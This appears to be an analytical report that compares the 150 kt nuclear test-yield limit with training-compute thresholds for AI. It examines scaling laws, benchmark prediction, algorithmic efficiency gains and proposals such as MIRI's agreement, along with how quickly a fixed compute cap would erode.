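The formula follows from the cube-root rule for blast. Suppose an explosion destroys a silo if it happens within a distance R. If the warheads scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one of them lands within R is

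P = 1 − (1/2)^((R/CEP)²)

R grows with the cube root of the yield, so (R/CEP)² is proportional to K. K therefore determines the chance that a working warhead will destroy a silo of a given hardness.

A warhead whose CEP equals R has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. If engineers halve the CEP, the exponent rises from 1 to 4 and the chance rises to 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. To get the same improvement from a bigger explosion, they would have to double R, which takes eight times the yield.

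A 150 kt warhead therefore has the same K as a 1.2 Mt warhead with twice the CEP. With a CEP of 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres), the smaller warhead has a K of 0.15^(2/3) / 0.1² ≈ 28. With a CEP of 0.2 nautical miles, the larger one has a K of 1.2^(2/3) / 0.2² ≈ 28. Cutting the CEP to a third raises K as much as multiplying the yield by 27. The treaty put no limit on guidance, which engineers can test by flying missiles without nuclear explosives on board.

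Greater accuracy can make up for lower yield only against small, hard targets. Making a 150 kt warhead more accurate doesn't increase how much of a city it destroys, and the blast from a 1.2 Mt warhead would still cover four times the area.

Engineers have since found a way to increase lethality without changing the yield or the CEP. In 2017 Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a new fuze that the US Navy had fitted to its W76 submarine warheads, which have a yield of about 100 kt. An ordinary fuze sets off the warhead at a fixed height. If the warhead is flying a little long, it passes the silo before it gets down to that height and explodes too far away. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude during its descent, calculates how far off course it is, and adjusts the height of the explosion. A warhead that would have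 overshot now explodes earlier and higher, above the silo and close enough to destroy it.

Kristensen and his co-authors estimated that the fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of the American ballistic missile force as a whole, though not of each warhead. The increase came largely from making a fairly small but numerous type of warhead able to threaten silos. They also argued that the upgrade would make Russia more fearful of a surprise attack, a separate judgement that depends partly on how Russian commanders see their own warning systems. The United States had carried out its last nuclear test in 1992, so even a complete ban on testing would not have stopped this upgrade.

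Better accuracy and fuzing raised what each kiloton of yield could achieve without changing the number in the rule, roughly as better algorithms do for each unit of training compute.

### What the limit did restrain

The Carter administration defended the 150 kt limit as a real restraint. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that ending large tests put a significant quantitative limit on competition in weapons development (*Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, 1977). He warned that higher-yield tests might resume if the Senate refused to ratify the treaties. The Special Coordination Committee's working group wanted ratification partly to prevent the Soviet Union from dropping the limit and returning to large tests.

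The pattern of later tests gives this argument some support. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce a plot of the yields of American tests from 1980 to 1984. It has one peak at 5 to 15 kt, which they attribute mostly to tests of primaries, and another near 150 kt, which they attribute to the treaty. If the designers had had no use for larger explosions, there would be no obvious reason for their tests to cluster near the limit.

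Both countries also seem to have kept to the 150 kt limit. OTA reports that extensive statistical studies found Soviet yields consistent with it. The two governments had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers can't predict a yield exactly. Repeated large violations would have been hard to hide. With seismic estimates uncertain by a factor of two, OTA calculated that a 300 kt test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kt or below. The chance that two such tests would both appear to be within the limit was about one in 1,600.

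Critics at the time complained that the 150 kt limit was too high, and most of the evidence about weapons supports them. The working group's paper says that about 300 of the more than 480 underground weapon tests the United States had carried out since 1963 were below 10 kt, so the limit could never have affected them. OTA found that the treaties had not reduced the number of tests and that the development of new types of warheads and bombs had continued. The limit also came late, if Timerbaev is right that the largest warheads were already finished.

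It is harder to say what would have happened without the treaty. Accurate missiles gave both militaries a reason to prefer several smaller warheads to one huge one, so the treaty was not the only reason for the absence of new multi-megaton designs. The limit did not prevent the W88, but its designers could test at only a third of full yield, so they had to accept more uncertainty or a more cautious design than if they could have tested the finished weapon.

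Test yield was therefore a loose proxy for the power of new weapons, but only within limits. The B83, the largest of the American examples, has eight times the yield allowed in a test, but by the cube-root rule its blast reaches only twice as far as that of a 150 kt explosion. Designers' calculations also become less certain the further a weapon's yield exceeds the tested yield. The test limit did not restrict accuracy in this way, so it restrained attacks on silos much less than it restrained the area a new warhead could flatten. It also capped the energy released by each test at 150 kt, however much designers learned to infer from the result.

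## How well training compute predicts capability

The cube-root rule for blast follows from geometry and would hold even for a bomb nobody has built. Researchers have no comparable rule for what a given amount of training compute will achieve, so they fit curves to models they have already trained. They have to do this in stages, and the fit gets looser at each one. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to raise its test scores, and higher test scores tend to go with more success at real tasks.

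### From compute to loss

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A loss of 2 means the right token typically gets a probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%. To predict all kinds of text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason, so a lower loss usually comes with broader abilities.

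At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power of the compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. But with such a small exponent, even a small difference in loss is worth a lot of compute. By the same formula, making up that 3% takes about 80% more.

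Two years later at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

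The two papers gave different advice about how to use more compute. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team using the same training schedule for runs of every length.

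Their own constants needed correcting too. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph in the 2022 paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.081 and the third is 0.075, so the loss is about 1.974. With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens each grow by √10 ≈ 3.16, which multiplies the second term by 10^−0.174 ≈ 0.67 and the third by 10^−0.183 ≈ 0.66. The loss falls to about 1.921.

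That is a drop of only 2.7%, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Most of the loss is the floor E, which no amount of training can remove. The part above the floor shrinks by a third, and each further tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of what remains.

The formula also gives quite different losses for models that used nearly the same compute:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss by the corrected formula |
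|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 |
| Hypothetical small model | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.031 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.921 |

Gopher was DeepMind's earlier and larger model. According to the formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of training data to parameters would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, scoring 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

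The hypothetical small model's loss is higher than Chinchilla's by more than ten times the compute would lower Chinchilla's loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers choose to train such small models because they cost less to run. The exact losses are extrapolated from a formula based on runs with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Still, compute predicts loss closely only if one also knows how the developer divided it between parameters and data.

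### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a small share of the tokens. A model can therefore improve on average without improving much at a particular task.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tests from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. On 18 tests (39%), scores followed a smooth curve that a researcher could extrapolate to larger models. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

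The 39% measures how often somebody could have predicted a larger model's score from smaller ones, not how often compute helps. In the other 61% of tests, scores that jump or climb unevenly still go up, and some flat results come from comparing models that are too similar. For instance, BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among one set of models but a clear one in a set with a wider range of losses.

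Training data accounts for some of the irregularity. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different collections of web text, using a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, both groups fell on the same curve relating loss to test score. When they measured it on computer code, one group scored much better than the other at the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports a more encouraging result from 2025, that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale and even architecture as long as the training data stays the same. A compute threshold counts operations regardless of the training data.

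### Abilities that appear abruptly

Sudden jumps are the most worrying irregularity for anyone setting a limit, because tests on smaller models would not help predict them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing until the model reaches a critical scale, then rises well above chance.

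In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps can come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The underlying skill improves smoothly, but a graph of correct answers stays flat and then shoots up. A measure that gives partial credit would have shown the improvement earlier.

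*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this reply on MMLU and a second multiple-choice benchmark, C-Eval. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct choice, and then the average error in its probabilities, instead of counting correct answers. With either measure, performance still rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain point. The choice of metric thus explains some jumps but not all, and *Small-Scale Experiments* reaches the same conclusion about later research.

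A jump that comes from strict scoring can also matter in practice. A cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if any step goes wrong, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and partial credit is useful mainly as an early warning.

The turning point in the 2024 experiments occurred at a particular level of loss. Models trained with the same compute can have different losses, so two models just under the same compute limit could fall on opposite sides of such a point.

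### From test scores to real tasks

Most single tests are useful for only a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by combining many tests on one scale. Their method is the basis of the Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

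score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply it climbs. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65.

One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* finds typical correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between pairs of tests, whether or not the two cover the same kind of skill.

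Ho and colleagues tested whether the index predicts performance on longer tasks by comparing it with the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Scores on the index predicted the logarithm of this horizon with an R² of 0.85, accounting for 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though it tests software work, as most of METR's tasks do.

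The general score is less informative about particular kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the best models' horizon for operating a computer through its screen or web pages was about fifty times shorter than in other fields. On one of the benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined. Better tools might therefore add a good deal of ability without more training. Ho and colleagues also found differences between developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on coding than the index predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a test with images.

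All of this evidence compares tests with other tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. Models' averages on the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation in their scores on these four. Zhu leaves open whether such scores predict how well a model does a real job. It is even harder to check whether they predict how much a model could help with misuse, because nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack.

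### What compute explains, and what it leaves open

There is much stronger evidence that more compute reliably improves a given method than that a compute figure reliably indicates a level of capability. People often confuse these two claims.

The scaling laws are part of that evidence, and the pattern survives in test scores. Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same algorithms and data for models of several sizes, and capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

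C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the method. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 to the capability score, a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By the formula that Ho and colleagues use to convert capability into time horizons, the model could then handle tasks about four times as long. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, arrives at a similar figure. With only four models in each generation, the slope is uncertain. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts the gain from a tenfold increase anywhere between 0.28 and 0.46.

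The largest study of the question, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It excludes reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer. The study estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, came from compute, release period, developer and everything else.

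Compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first part of the period, at 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best in the last, at 85%. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between them, and by the study's estimates this increase alone would have produced slightly more than the whole improvement. This comparison is the basis for the paper's finding that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the figure rests on an outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues consider very uncertain, but compute remained the main source of progress when they dropped all such estimates.

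However, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among 122 models from ten major developers. *AI Cartography* (2026), which used a different statistical method, links about 40% of the variation in benchmark scores to model size.

The 32% figure probably understates the connection between compute and capability. Many of the 809 entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so their compute figures are almost identical and can't explain why their scores differ. But models near the top of the sample's range used over a thousand times as much compute as those near the bottom, and we would expect compute to separate models that far apart. A regulator mostly has to judge models within about a factor of ten of a threshold, where compute differs less and other factors matter more.

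Mertens and colleagues also measured how much models differ after accounting for compute, release period and developer. They ranked the major developers' models by how much performance each got from its compute, and a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Two such models from the same company and period, trained with equal compute, might score 65% and 35%. On a test of difficult mathematics, the efficiency ratio was 186.

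If nuclear tests had a 41-fold spread, two devices from the same laboratory, both measured at 150 kt, could produce as much blast as ordinary explosions of 23 kt and 960 kt. No two real bombs with the same measured yield differ that much. The 41-fold spread is also wider than the tenfold gap between the European and American compute thresholds.

Some of this spread comes from specialisation. A model tuned for writing code may do poorly on exam questions without being less capable overall, and a single benchmark isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The Epoch index averages out much of this, but large gaps remain. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth as much training compute. At the average Llama slope, Grok 4's extra compute should have put it 0.27 ahead of GPT-5 on their scale, but it scored 0.14 lower.

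Zhu's data, from a public leaderboard in July 2026, suggest that training compute adds little to predictions of a current model's capability once its release date is known. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind models' scores. Adding compute, where Zhu had figures for it, explained little more, probably because newer models also tend to be larger. Predictions from release date and scale together accounted for 46% of the variation in the work-related benchmarks, compared with 77% for predictions from a model's other test scores.

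Compute and time are also hard to separate in the record of progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. Two quantities that rise together for years will correlate closely whether or not one causes the other, so a close correlation between capability and compute is weaker evidence of a causal link than it looks. Comparisons within one family of models, like those for Llama, avoid this problem.

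Missing data make the most advanced models the hardest to assess. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, left out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates. A regulator who could demand the true figures could plot the relationship more accurately, but the points would probably still be scattered. In the MIT study, only 16 of the 809 models depended on outside estimates of size and data, and the main results were much the same without them.

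## How better algorithms lower the compute a given capability needs

The compute needed for a given capability falls each year because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. A fixed limit on operations therefore allows more capable models each year, even if everyone obeys it.

Researchers describe this with effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

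effective compute = C × A(t)

Effective compute is C × A(t), where C is the number of operations in a training run and A(t) is how many times more efficient training methods have become between a reference date and time t. If the reference date is three years ago and methods are now ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. It should produce a model about as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP three years ago. The thresholds in law and in MIRI's proposal are based on C, with no adjustment for A.

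### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from a model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which soon replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need fewer operations. Developers have also improved their training recipes and their optimisers, the procedures that set how far to adjust each parameter. Chinchilla, for example, beat the larger Gopher largely because DeepMind divided the compute differently between parameters and text.

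Better data can save more compute than better model designs, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and the improvement in models was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

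The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That figure covers only public methods and very small runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because a large model can also learn from mediocre text. They also think a ratio of compute understates the value of work on architecture, since much of that work went into making huge runs possible.

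Engineering that keeps chips busy hardly affects A. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company that works hard to maintain its chips' efficiency while training ever larger models appears from outside to have more compute but no better algorithms. Such work makes it cheaper to reach a limit on operations without increasing what a developer can do within that limit.

### Measuring the rate

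The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, or how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Ho, Besiroglu and co-authors estimated it in a 2024 study of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, falling 2.8-fold each year and roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period. MIRI takes its figure of about threefold a year from this study, but adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend.

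The 2024 estimate has a statistical weakness, because models grew larger as methods improved. Whitfill later argued that correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of about ten, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

Ho and colleagues reduced the problem in 2025 by starting from the Llama families, where capability rose by an average of k = 0.168 for each unit of ln C. With that slope fixed, they could work out b, the part of capability that reflects the quality of the method, for every other model. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and capability stays the same, ln C must fall by 0.297/k, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

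e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The yearly fall in required compute could be anywhere from zero to 50-fold, mainly because k is so uncertain. The two older Llama families imply a four- or fivefold fall, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold fall, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. When they followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

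### Gains that depend on scale

Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain improvement by improvement. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. At this scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

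They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower, harder one. This happens whenever a new method's loss falls more steeply. If the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−α with the old method and as C^−β with the new one, the new method saves a factor proportional to

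C^(1 − α/β)

which rises with C as long as β is larger than α.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6-fold to everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and it does not cover recent advances in reinforcement learning.

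If this is right, a developer who must stay below a limit gains less from new algorithms than one who can keep increasing compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, about a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold. Researchers who can't run large experiments may also never discover methods that help only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

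The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. By the same extrapolation, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

Davidson doubts that scale explains much of the gain that companies measure today. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. That looks like a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should run its 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP and calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that smaller model. In the example, they would need 2.5 × 10^25, a gain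 of 2.5-fold. A company that compares its methods every year would thus overstate the gain only slightly. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses that they come from the first kind of calculation. He has no data from any company, and he asks companies to publish the gain with the effect of scale removed.

### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

Suppose a capability needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year. It comes within reach of a limit L after

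t = log(C₀/L) / log g

years. At a threefold fall each year, each factor of ten takes 1/log₁₀ 3 ≈ 2.1 years. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 after about 2.1 years and 10^24 after about 4.2. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough | Compute needed after three years |
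|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Reconstruction of 2012–2023 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2024 study, rounded | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 2025 central estimate | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Rumoured rate at AI companies | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

A limit of 10^24 would keep the capability that takes 10^26 today out of reach for six years at the slowest of these rates and two years at the fastest. The second tenfold reduction may also take longer than the first, since methods that save a lot of compute at 10^26 could save much less at 10^24.

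The yield needed to do a given amount of damage did not fall in a similar way, except that more accurate missiles needed less yield to destroy hardened targets. If the damage per kiloton had tripled every year, a 1.5 kt explosion would have done as much damage as a 150 kt one about four years after the limit took effect.

Better algorithms start to weaken a compute limit before it takes effect. MIRI assumes that its agreement would come into force one or two years after it is proposed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 operations would by then produce a model as capable as one that takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 operations at the time of the proposal, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1. If it falls tenfold a year, the same run would match one that takes 10^25 to 10^26 operations at the time of the proposal.

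Governments could lower the compute limit over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, MIRI's limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in about two years to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100 chips could then reach the limit in 73 days instead of 730, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller and shorter runs. The thresholds now in force don't adjust automatically. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act allows updates but contains no automatic formula.

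### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took considerably fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people had expected. He also disclosed that Anthropic has recommended a legal threshold of 10^25 operations since June.

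McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so his statement can't be used to calculate a rate. A model "under 10^26" might have taken 9 × 10^25 operations or a tenth of that. The statement is also a company's account of its own efficiency. Even so, it is direct evidence that a developer advanced the frontier while staying below the threshold in the American state laws. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Almost two years later, most of its new models were still below 10^26.

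The count includes post-training, according to a later clarification that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. backslashN thinks the statement is very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models take less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller clusters would need monitoring sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long.

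In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 and that the newest methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so matching that model would still take around 10^26. Both numbers are an outsider's estimates, but the argument is sound, because a limit should depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and many of the Claude models in McCandlish's count may not have them.

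OpenAI's recent figures also show faster progress, but they don't separate the effects of compute and algorithms. The company published the loss of 13 models, before reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and scaled up on the hardware it already had. Part of the sudden drop would then come from larger runs.

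### When AI does the research

McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a METR team studied internal performance data, compute and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

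The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

Others accept the acceleration but dispute its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-time speed-up a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, emphasises experiments. He borrows a model in which

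software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling research labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55 ≈ 1.5, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Allowing for such purchases, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

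If AI doubled the rate at which algorithms improve, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and every waiting time in the table's threefold row would halve. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 after 2.1 years. METR's figure can't be applied as directly, because it measures overall capability, including gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

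Whether the rate would keep rising depends partly on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If AI systems do the research and r is above 1, each improvement leads to enough extra research for the next to come sooner. If r is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress. Davidson's correction for scale matters under a hard cap on training compute, because developers could test new methods only at the permitted size.

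In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson concludes that a lasting acceleration of progress at fixed compute has become moderately more likely. He argues that extra research labour has already roughly doubled Anthropic's speed, so a shortage of compute for experiments can't be as severe a bottleneck as some economists believed. The shortage could still become serious later, and dependence on ever larger training runs could also slow progress.

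A cap would also change what researchers work on. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that laboratories held back by a limit on pre-training could spend the time finding better ways to train. That warning concerned a limit on loss, but it applies more strongly to a limit on operations, because a better algorithm lowers a model's loss and so brings it closer to a loss limit, but brings it no closer to a limit on operations. A cap on each run also doesn't restrict how many smaller experiments a company performs, just as the test ban didn't restrict the number of tests. Tadepalli takes his result as a reason to limit R&D compute as well.

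### Compute as a ranking

Better algorithms also let the largest training runs produce more capable models. If all developers had the same methods, A would be the same for everyone at a given date, and ranking them by C would give the same order as ranking them by effective compute. The compute needed for a given capability would fall each year, but the developer with the most compute would still have the strongest model. Gains that grow with scale would widen its lead. Davidson illustrates this with invented figures in which a mixture of experts multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25.

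Developers don't all have the same methods, however. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found within companies and periods is enough to reverse many rankings by compute. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. Compute is therefore a very good way to distinguish a leading laboratory from a university group, but a rather poor way to compare two leading laboratories.

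A rough ranking of developers is useful for a trigger, which only has to identify those whose models need testing this year. It is much less useful for a cap, which is supposed to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling regardless of how developers rank.

### Restricting research on algorithms

MIRI's proposed agreement tries to keep compute a meaningful proxy for capability by restricting research on algorithms as well as training. In runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use methods that existed before the agreement, and monitors would probably check each run against a list of them. Using a newer method would be a violation. MIRI argues that compute would track capability more closely under these rules, because scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data.

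MIRI calls this a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 operations with pre-agreement methods and data are too few to train a superintelligence, and that illicit research won't make 10^22 enough, since monitoring starts only at that level. The hundredfold gap provides some margin. If illicit research cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the requirement would take 4.2 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 operations. At tenfold a year, it would take two years. Secret researchers without large clusters would probably make slower progress than today's companies. But MIRI acknowledges that the ban would become harder to verify if AI systems able to do such research were widely available.

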